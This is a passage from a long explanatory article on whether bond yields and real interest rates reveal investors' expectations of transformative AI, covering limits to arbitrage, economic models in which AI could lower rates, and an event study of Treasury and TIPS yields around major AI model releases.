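Some asymmetry remains, mainly because of timing. A boom would show up in economic statistics while it was happening. On the same assumptions, a dollar is still worth 74 cents a year into 30% growth, and by then most savers would surely have changed their minds about the future. An investor who had bet on higher rates could then collect, even if nobody had believed her before the boom began. An investor who had bet on extinction could collect only if other people became convinced before it happened.

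A boom might also leave some people behind, so a worker who thinks AI will enrich everyone but her has a strong reason to bet on the boom as insurance, but nobody has a similar reason to bet on extinction. Other people might want more money even in a very rich world, to buy scarce things such as land or to influence what happens next. Expected growth can also raise interest rates by increasing firms' demand for capital, which expected extinction cannot do.

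## Would better-informed investors correct a wrong interest rate?

Chow and colleagues allow that the market may be wrong, in which case traders could make at least $1 trillion in US government bonds alone. The rate is less likely to be wrong if that money is easy to collect.

### Where the trillion dollars comes from

The estimate uses a bond's duration, which is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US Treasuries at the time, with an average duration of about four years. A three-point rise in yields, roughly what Cotra's forecast implied, would cut the value of those holdings by 12%, or $2.04 trillion. Chow and colleagues then assumed that only rates beyond ten years would rise. Bonds with those maturities account for 55% of the market's sensitivity to interest rates, which leaves $1.1 trillion,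 and they rounded down.

Bondholders would lose this amount, but traders could gain only part of it. To collect all of it, short sellers would have to sell the equivalent of every long-term Treasury in private hands at today's price, and the price would fall long before they finished. Most Treasuries also give no protection against inflation, so a fall in expected inflation could offset part of the rise in real rates. Still, the mistake would be enormous by the standards of financial markets, and the post argues that skilled investors are unlikely to overlook even a few hundred billion dollars. But each trader compares only her own likely gain with the cost and risk of her own position.

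### Selling a long bond short

Suppose an inflation-linked zero-coupon bond yields 2% and will pay $100 in today's dollars in 30 years. An investor borrows the bond and sells it for $55.21. If the yield jumps to 4% the next day, she can buy it back for $30.83, return it and keep $24.38, or 44% of the sale price.

More likely, she has to wait. At an unchanged yield, the bond's real price rises by 2% a year as the payment gets closer, and she will have to pay that higher price to buy the bond back. If the $55.21 earns 1% after inflation in the meantime, waiting costs her about 1% of the position a year, or 55 cents in the first year, plus the owner's fee for lending the bond, which the table leaves out.

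| Time until she buys the bond back | Her cash, with interest | Price of the bond at a 4% yield | Result if the yield has risen to 4% | Result if it is still 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $55.21 | $30.83 | +$24.38 | $0 |
| 10 years | $60.98 | $45.64 | +$15.34 | −$6.31 |
| 20 years | $67.36 | $67.56 | −$0.20 | −$14.67 |

If she has to wait twenty years, she loses a little money even though she was right. By then the bond has only ten years left, so its price moves much less when the yield changes. She could avoid that by switching to a new 30-year bond from time to time, but she would still pay the yearly cost.

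Small investors can buy funds that do the short selling for them. Chow and colleagues mention one that bets against long-term Treasuries with three times its investors' money, and estimate that a three-percentage-point rise in rates would earn 162%. That estimate is too simple if the rise takes years, because such funds reset their borrowing every day, and over several years the return can differ greatly from three times the fall in bond prices.

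Anyone who took the basic trade when the post appeared has profited so far, though not necessarily from being right about AI. The rise in the 30-year real yield between the end of 2022 and August 2026 would have cut the real price of a 30-year zero-coupon bond by about a quarter.

### Borrowing to spend

The other trade, which doesn't depend on anyone else changing their mind, is to borrow for a long time at a fixed rate and spend the money now or give it away. Someone who borrows $100 at a real rate of 2% and repays it all after 30 years owes $181. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct by then, her expected repayment is $91.

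Few people can borrow as cheaply as the US government, though. At a real rate of 4%, she would owe $324 and expect to repay $162, equivalent to a rate of 1.6% a year. She would still consider the loan cheap, but much of the advantage would be gone.

She also can't borrow as much as she would like. A bank lends against her income and property, and expecting AI to change the world doesn't increase either. A household can usually borrow a large sum for 30 years at a fixed rate only against a house. Once she has borrowed all she can, she can spend her savings faster until they run out. Each believer can therefore bring forward only a limited amount of spending.

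### Why traders may leave the mistake alone

A short seller has to post collateral, because the bond's owner wants to be sure of getting the bond back. If the bond's price rises, her broker asks for more collateral, and if she can't provide it, the broker closes the position at a loss. Suppose the yield in the example falls from 2% to 1%. The bond now costs $74.19, so she has lost 34% of what she sold it for. If her own money came to 30% of the position, she has nothing left, and she won't gain from the closed position if the yield later rises to 4%.

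Real yields have moved against such bets by more than that. The 30-year yield fell enough from its 2015–2019 average to its November 2021 low to raise the price of a 30-year zero-coupon bond by 49%. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that their trade does not offer a risk-free profit.

Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage. In a September 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin said that both theory and evidence suggest these limits matter more when a trade takes longer to pay off. He gave the example of betting on a US presidential election four years ahead. People with no chance of winning can have surprisingly good odds, because anyone who bets against them has to tie up money for four years when it could earn more elsewhere.

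Professional investors also have employers and clients who won't wait long for a bet to pay off. One commenter on the post by Chow and colleagues pointed out that nobody at Jane Street, a large trading firm, makes interest-rate bets that could take years. An employee who wanted to would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere. Similarly, a fund manager whose clients can withdraw after one bad year may be certain that AI will transform the economy in 2040, but she will short bonds only if she expects other investors to start agreeing with her within a year or so.

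### How much money would it take?

Other commenters doubted that people who expect transformative AI soon had enough money to matter. One argued that even if investors with $1 trillion were convinced, they could buy only a small part of the AI, chip and cloud computing industries, because everyone else would sell to them as prices rose. The same commenter recalled prediction markets on whether Donald Trump would overturn the 2020 election. Well-informed people had good reason to bet that he wouldn't, and many did, but for a while they were outnumbered by enthusiasts with money to bet that he would.

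One of the post's authors replied that the government bond market is vastly larger than political betting markets, where some sites cap each person's stake, and that easy profits are much harder to find in bonds. The author added that prices can move without much trading. When everyone learns the same news and draws the same conclusion, the price jumps because nobody will sell at the old price.

The second point doesn't help much here, because investors disagree about AI. Someone who thinks 30% growth is unrealistic will buy the bonds that a believer sells. The market's size attracts more skilled traders, but it also means that any group of them needs far more money to move the price.

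Whether a small group of investors could move the interest rate depends on whose beliefs set it, and Halperin has given two answers. He told the Future of Life Institute that prices reflect the beliefs of the marginal trader, the person on the point of buying or selling, who is plausibly better informed than most. He began with the same answer when Benzell and Fradkin asked him in *Basil Halperin*, an episode of their economics podcast. Fradkin objected that if beliefs differ, the marginal trader should be someone in the middle. Halperin then said he thinks of asset prices as an average of beliefs weighted by wealth, and perhaps also by willingness to take risks. He added that the theory of asset prices when investors disagree is surprisingly underdeveloped.

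The second answer seems safer, and it gives believers much less influence. The best-known investor among them is Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose arguments with Halperin inspired the original post. Aschenbrenner has since started a hedge fund called Situational Awareness, and expects interest rates to rise once bond traders take notice. Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that the fund had reportedly reached $1.5 billion, with a return of 47%. The $1.5 billion is about 0.009% of the $17 trillion of Treasuries in the post's estimate. If the fund put everything into shorting Treasuries with tenfold leverage, it could sell less than 0.1% of them.

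In principle, investors who are right gain influence as their profits grow and others copy them, but this can be slow. A fund that started with $1.5 billion would need about 12 years to reach $170 billion, or 1% of those Treasuries, even if it made 47% every year. If transformative AI arrived sooner, the rate could stay wrong until shortly before then.

### Do investors think about transformative AI at all?

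The most popular criticism in the forum discussion came from a commenter who doubted that anyone studied AI and interest rates as seriously as analysts study companies. The commenter wrote that a trading firm's internal messages would contain no estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, and that a price can't reflect information that no trader has.

Some replied that AI was already so widely discussed that many investors must have considered it. Another reply was that it didn't matter whether traders had rejected short timelines or never considered them. Either way, they would be missing a large profit if those timelines were right, and people have a strong incentive to look for large profits. This argument seems to overstate the incentive, which is weak for someone who can't hold a position long enough to profit.

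There is little direct evidence of what investors believed. Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that he had seen no definitive survey of Wall Street. In the latest figures he knew of, banks' and consultancies' average forecasts of growth over the next ten years had hardly changed, although a few forecasters were much more optimistic. He thought ideas about transformative AI were spreading fairly quickly through the financial industry, but that very few people there had considered them two or three years earlier.

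That last remark weakens the original argument. Halperin thinks interest rates were especially useful for forecasting AI before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, because so few people were trying to forecast it in other ways. But if hardly anyone in finance was thinking about transformative AI then, the low rates of that time are weak evidence about how likely it was. Today's rates should be more informative, because more of the people who set them have at least heard the arguments.

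Surveys could show whether investors had rejected the idea of transformative AI or never considered it. They couldn't settle the matter, because they usually give each respondent equal weight, whereas people with more money have more influence on prices. Surveys would be more useful if they had separate questions about growth and extinction, and about the next five years and the next thirty.

A betting market on AI would be more direct. Halperin complained to Benzell and Fradkin that he could find no long-term, real-money market on when advanced AI will arrive. The best he knew of was a contract on Kalshi, an American prediction market, on whether a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030. A machine could pass that test without changing economic growth much. Chow and colleagues would like to see financial contracts whose payments depend on GDP many years ahead,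 which would at least separate expected growth from other influences on interest rates.

### Should we assume that the market is right?

The main reason to start with the market's view is that people who try to beat the market usually fail, including many who felt sure they knew something. Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that even someone who thinks she has found one badly priced asset trusts the market's price for nearly everything else. Successful bets also get more attention than failed ones. When Halperin was about 14, he put a few hundred dollars into the chipmaker TSMC on his father's advice. He sold in the week the market hit bottom in the financial crisis, and so missed one of the best investments of the following decades.

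Share prices have also sometimes seemed to reflect information that was not public. Chow and colleagues mention that after the space shuttle Challenger exploded, share prices appeared to indicate which company was responsible before there was any official finding. Halperin described research by Suresh Naidu and co-authors on coups that the CIA helped to organise. Shares in companies that stood to gain rose beforehand, presumably because people who knew of the plans were buying.

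Forum users argued at length about whether investors reacted too slowly to COVID-19. A post on the forum had warned about the virus on 26 January 2020, and one user's household was stocking up for a pandemic on 6 February, but American share prices did not begin to crash until 20 February. Another user defended investors after finding that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries besides China each reported ten or more new cases. On this view, investors were waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading outside China, and sold as soon as they had it.

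Even on the critics' account, investors reacted to the virus only a few weeks late. That delay would hardly matter to someone using interest rates to forecast AI, unless AI progressed extremely fast. But evidence about the virus arrived every day and everyone knew what a pandemic was, whereas investors may have to wait many years for comparable evidence about growth in the 2040s. The successes above, like the lithium story, also concern events that had just happened or were about to happen.

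Halperin partly agrees. He told the Future of Life Institute that the market view was most useful as evidence against very short timelines, because markets should be more efficient over short periods. It made him substantially more confident that *AI 2027*, a scenario in which human-level AI arrives within a couple of years, was unlikely. Although he uses market efficiency as a starting point, he said he thought transformative AI much more likely than the market did, and that he had moved at least half of his working time to the economics of AI.

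Fradkin worried that a correction would come too late to be useful. He doubted that investors with enough money to move the rate would become convinced of 30% growth before other economic statistics made it obvious. Halperin answered that interest rates should rise first because they depend on expected growth, but he accepted that this depends on how efficient markets are. If Fradkin is right, a low rate would show only that the boom had not visibly begun.

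### What a profit on AI shares shows

People who expected rapid progress in AI have often preferred shares to bonds. In September 2025 Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had risen by about 1,000% since the post appeared. A critic on the forum had predicted this preference, arguing that AI shares offered a larger profit for the same capital, so believers would affect share prices first.

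Those gains are some evidence that the believers understood AI better than most investors did, but much weaker evidence that bonds are mispriced. Nvidia's shareholders can make large gains in an economy growing 3% a year, as long as other companies keep buying its chips. The trade against bonds pays only if real rates rise, and the argument for a large rise depends on much faster growth or a serious risk of extinction.

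The preference for shares also makes bond prices less likely to reflect what believers know. An investor who is convinced that AI will transform the economy, and has limited collateral, will use it where she expects the highest return. As long as that is Nvidia shares, she has no reason to trade 30-year Treasuries, even if she is sure their price is wrong.

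## Could investors expect an AI growth boom while real rates stay low?

Believers' preference for AI shares is one reason that bond prices might not reflect an expected boom. Some economists also argue that real rates could stay low, or fall, even if every investor expected the boom and traded on it. Low rates would then be weak evidence about whether investors believe in transformative AI.

These economists accept that people lend less when they expect to need money less in the future, but they doubt that a richer economy always makes bond buyers expect this. The gains might go to other people, or to people who save most of what they get. Growth might also make government bonds safer, or bring new products that people will want money to buy.

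### When bond buyers lose out

The simple Ramsey rule assumes that savers expect their own consumption to grow as fast as the whole economy's. Caleb Maresca drops this assumption in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. Andrews and Farboodi explain the mechanism: AI shifts wealth towards people who hold risky assets such as shares. The people who set the price of safe bonds may own few shares, and their work may lose value. If they expect to be poorer during the boom, they have a reason to save before it.

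Suppose σ is 1, ρ is 1%, and bond buyers expect their consumption to grow by 2% a year, so the real rate is 3%. If they now expect it to shrink by 1% a year, the rate falls to 0%, whatever happens to the economy as a whole. Total growth could still be 11%, but if bond buyers do 60% of the spending, everyone else's spending would have to grow by 29% in the first year.

In Maresca's baseline, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to over 20%. Bond yields fall only slightly at any maturity, even if firms adopt AI very quickly, so someone who watched only bond yields would hardly notice that investors had changed their growth expectations.

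The simple example leaves out borrowers. People who expect their spending to grow by 29% a year should be keen to borrow at 0%, and by the Ramsey rule they would borrow at any rate below 30%. If everyone could borrow and lend freely and nobody faced risk, the winners would borrow from the losers until both groups planned for their spending to grow by 11% a year. The real rate would then be 12%, the same as if everyone had shared the gains equally.

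Inequality can keep the rate low only if something stops the winners from borrowing. Banks might not lend enough against wealth that doesn't exist yet. The winners might also be so unsure of their future wealth that they don't want to borrow against it, which would fit with an equity premium of over 20%. But the uncertainty would have to be enormous. For them not to want to borrow at 0%, the standard deviation of their yearly spending growth would have to be about 77 percentage points with σ at 1, or about 34 points with σ at 5.

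### Does explosive growth have to spread?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give two replies to the objection about inequality. The first is that asset prices weight investors by wealth, so the people who gain most from AI should have the most influence on interest rates. The second is that growth of 30% a year would be so fast that the gains would have to spread.

The first reply is right that rich people can push rates up without borrowing, because they can sell the bonds they already own. Once they have sold them all, the rate depends on the people who still want bonds. Those buyers need enough money to hold the whole supply, which is difficult if their incomes are falling. Wealth therefore matters, but a simple average weighted by wealth may exaggerate the winners' influence.

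Chow and colleagues' analysis of incomplete markets holds fixed which household is most eager to save and how closely its income follows national income. AI might change both, so the analysis does not rule out the objection. Andrews and Farboodi report only that the 2026 version reaches similar conclusions in "some" models with incomplete markets.

The second reply is easier to check with arithmetic. Suppose bond buyers do 60% of all spending today. The table shows how small their share would have to become to leave them no better off than now, with growth compounding continuously as in the Ramsey rule.

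| Growth of the whole economy | Share after 10 years | Share after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 36% | 13% |
| 11% a year | 20% | 2.2% |
| 30% a year | 3% | 0.007% |

After 30 years of explosive growth, even a tiny state pension paid out of national income would make them richer. They could much more plausibly miss out on ten years of 11% growth. Maresca's result is therefore a stronger objection to using bond yields to detect a large boom than to using them to detect decades of 30% growth.

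But real yields can stay low even if bond buyers see only a chance of missing out. Suppose they think they are equally likely to share fully in 30% growth or to be left with spending that shrinks by 1% a year. With σ at 1, the 30-year real yield is 2.3%, less than the 3% they would want if they expected ordinary growth. The yield is lower because almost all of the bond's value to them comes from the case in which they miss out. Any chance of missing out above about 41% lowers the yield relative to ordinary growth, and with σ at 3 that threshold falls to about 7%.

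This seems to me the main weakness of the second reply. Explosive growth may well spread, but the reply works only if savers are confident that it will reach them.

### A race to own AI

In February 2025, about a year before the paper on falling rates, Maresca reached the opposite conclusion from a different assumption about inequality. In the earlier model, transformative AI arrives at an uncertain date, replaces all human workers and raises productivity growth to 30% a year. Each household then receives AI labour according to how much capital it owns on that date. In the baseline, a household that is 10% richer than another gets 10% more AI labour. The total amount of labour is fixed, so one household can get a larger share only if others get less.

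Capital becomes more attractive if owning it would give a household more AI labour once AI arrives. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI arrives next year, and that another $100 of capital would then bring a household AI labour worth $150. That chance is worth $7.50, so the household will lend the $100 to someone else only if the loan pays 7.5 percentage points more than the capital's ordinary return.

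The one-year interest rate is about 10% with Cotra's forecast of when AI will arrive and about 16% with the Metaculus forecast. If wealth doesn't affect who gets the AI labour, the rate is about 3% with either forecast. Thirty-year rates rise too, from 7.2% to 12.2% with Cotra's dates and from 5.7% to 12.5% with Metaculus's. The return on capital, however, falls because everyone is building more of it. Households give up a lot of consumption to compete for AI labour, but because they are all alike in the model, they end up with the same share of it as before.

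The size of the effect is hard to believe. Households in the model begin by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces, which even Maresca considers extreme. He also points out that the average household probably doesn't share the forecasts he uses.

The direction of the effect depends on a less obvious assumption, that owning capital gives a household a claim on AI labour but owning bonds doesn't. If bonds also gave a claim, households competing for AI labour would be just as happy to own them, and the interest rate would fall along with the return on capital. It isn't clear why someone with a million dollars in Treasuries when AI arrives should get none of the AI labour that a million dollars in factories would bring.

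In both of Maresca's models, a worker who fears that AI will take her job has a reason to save. If she can buy a share of the gains from AI, she will sell bonds to do so, which helps push interest rates up. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models investors who buy AI shares as this kind of insurance. If she can't buy a share of the gains, or doesn't trust shares, she will put her savings into safe bonds, which helps push rates down.

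### When the rich save most of the gains

Rates could also fall without anyone becoming poorer. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) assumes that owners of capital value wealth for its own sake, as well as for what it can buy. The richer they are, the lower the return at which they are content to hold on to their wealth. Workers in the model own nothing and spend their wages. Once the economy has settled down, the real rate is

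*R* = ρ/(1 + θ*W*),

where *W* is the owners' wealth and θ is the strength of their desire for wealth itself. If θ is zero, the rate equals ρ however rich they are. If θ is positive, the rate falls as they get richer.

AI makes them richer because data centres take over work that people used to do, and the income goes to whoever owns the data centres. Wages never fall in this model, because firms that install AI also install more ordinary equipment for people to work with. But workers get a smaller share of total income.

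Some evidence suggests that saving by the rich affects the market for safe assets. In *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020) used American tax records from 1963 to 2019 to trace whose savings financed what. They found that saving by the richest 1% had risen sharply since the 1980s, and estimated that this rise increased demand for safe assets as much as the better-known inflow of foreign savings did.

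In Caballero's model, however, rates are low only after the boom. The economy can settle with little AI capital or with a lot, but it moves from the low level to the high one only if investors overestimate returns for a while. They bid up the price of capital, firms build more of it, and the competition for funds pushes the real rate up. Disappointing returns eventually bring prices back down. If firms have installed enough AI capital by then, the economy continues to the high level, where the real rate is lower than before the boom. Otherwise it returns to the low level.

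Andrews and Farboodi cite this model as a possible explanation for why good news about AI would lower Treasury yields, since richer investors would want more safe assets. The June 2026 version of Caballero's paper doesn't support that explanation very well, because the real rate rises during the boom. A 30-year bond would cover both the boom and the period after it, so its yield could still fall if investors foresaw the lower rates to come. But the investors in Caballero's model treat the high returns they think they see as permanent.

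The model is also of little use for studying explosive growth. With the numbers Caballero uses for his graphs, the real rate works out at about 3.0% before the boom and 2.6% after it, and output ends up about 10% higher. He calls these numbers illustrative, so the exact sizes don't matter much. But output stops growing once the economy settles in either state. While consumption is growing, each extra percentage point of growth still adds a percentage point to the real rate in his formula, as in the Ramsey rule with σ at 1. If growth stayed at 30%, the owners' desire for wealth would have to be extremely strong to offset the effect on the rate.

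### When growth makes government debt safer

Investors demand a higher yield on government debt when they fear default or inflation. Faster growth would bring in more tax and make both less likely. For this reason, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good news about AI could lower Treasury yields.

The argument starts from rules of thumb published by the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for Congress. If productivity grows by 0.1 percentage points a year less than expected over a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending, which Congress doesn't set each year. Tax revenue rises and falls with incomes, while the cost of Medicare depends mostly on how many people turn 65. When growth speeds up, revenue therefore rises by more than mandatory spending, which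 helps the government's budget.

Kung and colleagues then apply these responses to a 30-year budget forecast and discount the results. An extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year adds $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt, or about 4% of the roughly $32 trillion it was worth. They estimate that nominal Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points if investors fully took this into account. Elsewhere in the same post they put the fall at 101 basis points, which is about what a 4% price rise implies for bonds with a duration of four years. With an extra half a point of growth, federal debt would reach 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%.

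In their calculation, the real interest rate rises roughly one-for-one with productivity growth in the long run. If the rate were held fixed, the gain from 0.1 points of growth would be $2.5 trillion instead of $1.3 trillion. Treasury yields still fall in their account because the extra yield investors demand for risk shrinks by more than the underlying real rate rises.

Part of the effect would not show up in TIPS. Of the 101 basis points, they attribute 39 to lower expected inflation, which TIPS holders are already protected against. They attribute 44 to a smaller term premium and 17 to a higher convenience yield, which is the return investors give up because Treasuries are so safe and easy to sell.

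The gain depends on Congress saving the money. Kung and colleagues note that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. AI might also shift income from wages to capital, as in the models above. The government could then lose payroll tax revenue while the economy grows, and rules of thumb based on ordinary growth might be too optimistic.

Their estimate is also sensitive to assumptions about the distant future. The budget surpluses they forecast for the next 30 years have a total present value of minus $12.5 trillion. All of the debt's value therefore comes from surpluses after 2055, which they set at whatever level explains the current market price.

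Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of this mechanism around the AI releases they studied. If investors had become less worried about an American default, insurance against it should have become cheaper, but the price of five-year cover mostly moved as usual. They also thought the extra yield on company bonds might rise if only the government's debt had become safer, but they found no such rise when the AI news was good. They warn that the bond evidence is hard to interpret, because AI news can also change the risk of lending to firms that depend on AI. The price of default insurance also doesn't show whether investors had become less afraid of inflation.

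Even if the mechanism is real, it can offset only a limited rise in yields from expected growth. Suppose worries about the government's finances add one percentage point to the 30-year real yield. Good news can remove at most that one point. This could easily offset the effect of an extra half a point of expected growth, but not that of an even chance of 30% growth, which would add 2.3 points to the yield.

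### When there are new things to buy

In a January 2025 post on Marginal Revolution, Nicholas Decker objects to treating growth as one thing. Growth lets people buy more of the same goods, but it also lets them buy goods that didn't exist before. His example is television sets, which have become both cheaper and much better. If AI mainly improved what a dollar can buy, people might want more dollars in the future and so save more.

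Better versions of the same goods don't always have this effect. Suppose everything people buy becomes twice as good, while prices and spending stay the same. Each extra dollar buys twice as much quality, but people already enjoy twice as much of it, so they value any addition less. If σ is 1, the two effects cancel and a future dollar is worth what it was before. If σ is 2, it is worth half as much. Only if σ is below 1 is it worth more, as Decker's argument requires. (If the price index treats better quality as a fall in price, measured growth rises and the ordinary Ramsey rule applies.)

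The argument works better for entirely new kinds of goods. Suppose people divide their spending equally among all the kinds available and tire of each one as they buy more of it. What matters is then how much they spend on each kind. If the number of kinds grows at the rate *v*, the real rate is

*r* = ρ + σ(*g* − *v*).

With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 30% a year gives a real rate of 31% if there is nothing new to buy. If the number of kinds of product also grows by 30% a year, the rate is 1%, because new products give people a reason to save. For example, even someone with plenty of everything else might save for decades to afford an AI-designed treatment that added twenty healthy years to their life.

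Chow and colleagues accept this exception. According to Andrews and Farboodi, an appendix to the 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper lists models in which growth from AI could leave real yields flat or lower them. The list includes models with a growing variety of goods, such as those of Scanlon (2019) and Trammell (2024).

It is hard to say how much this exception matters. Past growth also brought many new goods, so estimates of how real rates respond to growth already include their usual effect. This may be part of the reason Chow and colleagues' average estimate is low, at about half a point for each extra point of growth. New goods might also help explain why American real rates tended to be lower over the long run when productivity grew faster. But for rates to stay low during an AI boom, new goods would have to make up a much larger share of growth than they usually have.

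### Which observations would help?

Each explanation makes different predictions about who wants to own bonds and what happens to wages:

| Explanation | Who wants more bonds | Wages | Real yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond buyers lose out | People with few shares whose work loses value | Fall, or lag far behind | Slightly lower |
| The rich save the gains | The richest households | Don't fall | Higher during the boom, lower after it |
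| Government debt becomes safer | People who worried about the government's finances | No clear prediction | Lower on Treasuries than on other safe assets |
| New goods | Savers in general | No clear prediction | Little changed, or lower |
| Race to own AI | Hardly anyone | Go to the owners of AI when it arrives | Much higher |

Records of who buys bonds after good news about AI would be especially useful. Buying mostly by ordinary workers and their pension funds would support Maresca's 2026 model, while buying by the richest households would support the saving mechanism in Caballero's model. Total purchases wouldn't help, because someone sells or issues every bond that someone else buys.

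Surveys could ask savers about their own future spending as well as the economy's growth. Savers who expect a boom but don't expect to benefit from it would fit Maresca's account. If savers instead expect to be much richer and still want to save more, new goods or a desire for wealth itself would explain this better.

Comparing governments would help test the fiscal explanation. If that explanation is right, good news about AI should lower yields most for governments with large debts and tax revenue that rises quickly with growth, and less for governments that owe little. If real yields fell equally for both, the cause would probably be something that affects savers everywhere.

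Yields already provide some evidence. If investors were racing to own AI, interest rates should be far above any recent level, so either people don't hold the beliefs that Maresca assumed in 2025 or the race isn't happening. The implied real rate for lending between year 10 and year 30 has roughly doubled since 2022, when it should have fallen if investors had come to expect the low rates that Caballero describes after a boom. Worries about government debt could be hiding that effect, though.

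Investors could also fear extinction without real rates rising, if they expected an unequal boom as well. If the expected boom lowered the safe rate by three percentage points, an expected extinction hazard of 3% a year would bring the rate back to where it started.

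## How have bond yields moved when new AI models were released?

Long-term US bond yields tended to fall around the dates when AI companies released major new models. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should have risen if investors took the new models as a sign that explosive growth or extinction was closer. Economists proposed several of the explanations above to account for the fall.

The result comes from an event study by Andrews and Farboodi, which tests whether prices moved unusually around the dates when news arrived. An event study needs only the change in yields over a few weeks, so it avoids the problem of the unknown baseline. Other news also arrives in those weeks, and its effect on yields averages out only if the study covers enough dates and no other events that move yields tend to happen around them.

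### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi study the flagship models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They chose these companies because their models ranked most consistently near the top of Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The sample has 30 release dates, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025, with 16 of them in 2025.

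They follow zero-coupon yields from 15 or 30 trading days (about three or six weeks) before each release to the same number of days after it. The windows start early because outsiders sometimes see a model before the public does. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, received a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

On a simple average across the release dates, Treasury yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later. A fall of ten basis points raises the price of a 30-year zero-coupon bond by about 3%.

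A simple average is misleading when releases come close together, because it counts the same movement in yields towards several releases. For their main results, Andrews and Farboodi instead estimate the typical change in yields on each day relative to a release, such as three days before or ten days after. If a day falls three days before one release and ten days after another, the method treats its change as the sum of the two typical changes. Adding up the daily estimates gives the total movement around a release. The method assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up, which they admit is an imperfect solution.

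### Could the falls be chance?

Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test to see how often such falls occur by chance. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real list, and repeated the calculation for every set. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a movement at least as extreme as the real one if releases had no effect. With 15-day windows, the p-value for ten-year TIPS is 0.01.

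The permutation test treats release dates as random within each year, but a company might hurry out its own model after a rival's launch. The second test, a time-shift test, keeps the real release dates and slides the history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. If releases don't affect yields, the correct alignment should look no more unusual than the shifted ones. This test allows any pattern of releases but assumes that daily changes in yields behaved the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so it leaves out the eight release dates after 7 July 2025.

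Andrews and Farboodi report results for seven Treasury maturities and five TIPS maturities. Running twelve tests gives a good chance of finding at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck, so they correct the p-values by comparing the most extreme of the twelve real results with the most extreme of the twelve in each set of random or shifted data. The table gives the corrected p-values and divides the releases by whether forecasters came to expect advanced AI sooner ("faster") or later ("slower").

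| | Random dates, 15-day windows | Random dates, 30-day windows | Shifted yields, 15-day windows | Shifted yields, 30-day windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All releases | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| "Faster" releases | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| "Slower" releases | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, only one of the four p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller p-value for each method to also account for the choice between two windows. That gives 0.078 for random dates and 0.16 for shifted yields, so the evidence that yields fall around AI releases in general is fairly weak. The evidence is considerably stronger for the "faster" releases, where doubling gives 0.014 and 0.06.

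### Good and bad news about AI progress

The forecasts come from a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will appear. To count, a single system must pass a demanding Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on several tests of knowledge. Andrews and Farboodi compared the median forecast 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after it. The forecast date moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13.

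Yields fell around the "faster" releases and did not change significantly around the "slower" ones. The size of the forecast changes mattered too. When Andrews and Farboodi ranked the 30 dates by the change in the forecast and by the change in the ten-year TIPS yield, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match. The corrected p-value for these correlations is 0.003 with 15-day windows but 0.44 with 30-day windows, so the match is clear for about three weeks after a release and then can't be distinguished from chance.

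This is the best evidence that the falls are related to AI. An unrelated event could lower yields around a release, but it's less obvious why it would lower them most when forecasters were becoming more optimistic about AI progress. The match still doesn't prove that the releases caused the falls, because each forecast change covers about six weeks, in which forecasters and investors may both have been reacting to something else.

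If good news about AI progress lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but Andrews and Farboodi don't find that. They suggest the "slower" releases were not bad news. On a separate Metaculus question about whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the "faster" releases and 0.5 points around the "slower" ones. But almost all of that difference comes from releases in 2022 and 2023. Since then the probability has been too close to 100% to rise much, so changes in it are very weak evidence about the 23 releases in 2024 and 2025.

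Real yields fell at every maturity around the "faster" releases, but they fell most for short-term TIPS. This is also hard to explain if investors were revising their views about the distant future, because a change in beliefs about the 2040s should hardly affect a two-year bond. Investors might have expected AI to affect the economy almost at once, or they might have been changing their forecasts of Federal Reserve policy for reasons unrelated to AI.

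### Treasuries against TIPS

If the releases had only made extinction seem less likely, the price ratio between a Treasury bond and a TIPS that pay on the same date would not have changed.

Andrews and Farboodi find that, for bonds of nine years or more, Treasury prices rose relative to TIPS prices when new models were released, by more than is usual for random dates. The result became more significant as maturity increased. They conclude that a lower chance of extinction or extreme abundance can't be the only cause of the falls in yields.

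The conclusion is correct, but it doesn't rule out a change in the chance of extinction as the cause of a move in real yields. Suppose the 20-year Treasury yield falls by 0.12 percentage points around a release and the 20-year TIPS yield falls by 0.08. The Treasury's price rises by about 2.3% and the TIPS's by about 1.6%, so the ratio of the Treasury's price to the TIPS's rises by a little under 1%. Something other than the chance of extinction must have changed, but it may only have been expected inflation. Lower expected inflation would explain the extra 0.04-point fall in the Treasury yield, while a lower chance of extinction could still explain the whole fall in the real yield. A change in the liquidity premium on TIPS would also move the ratio.

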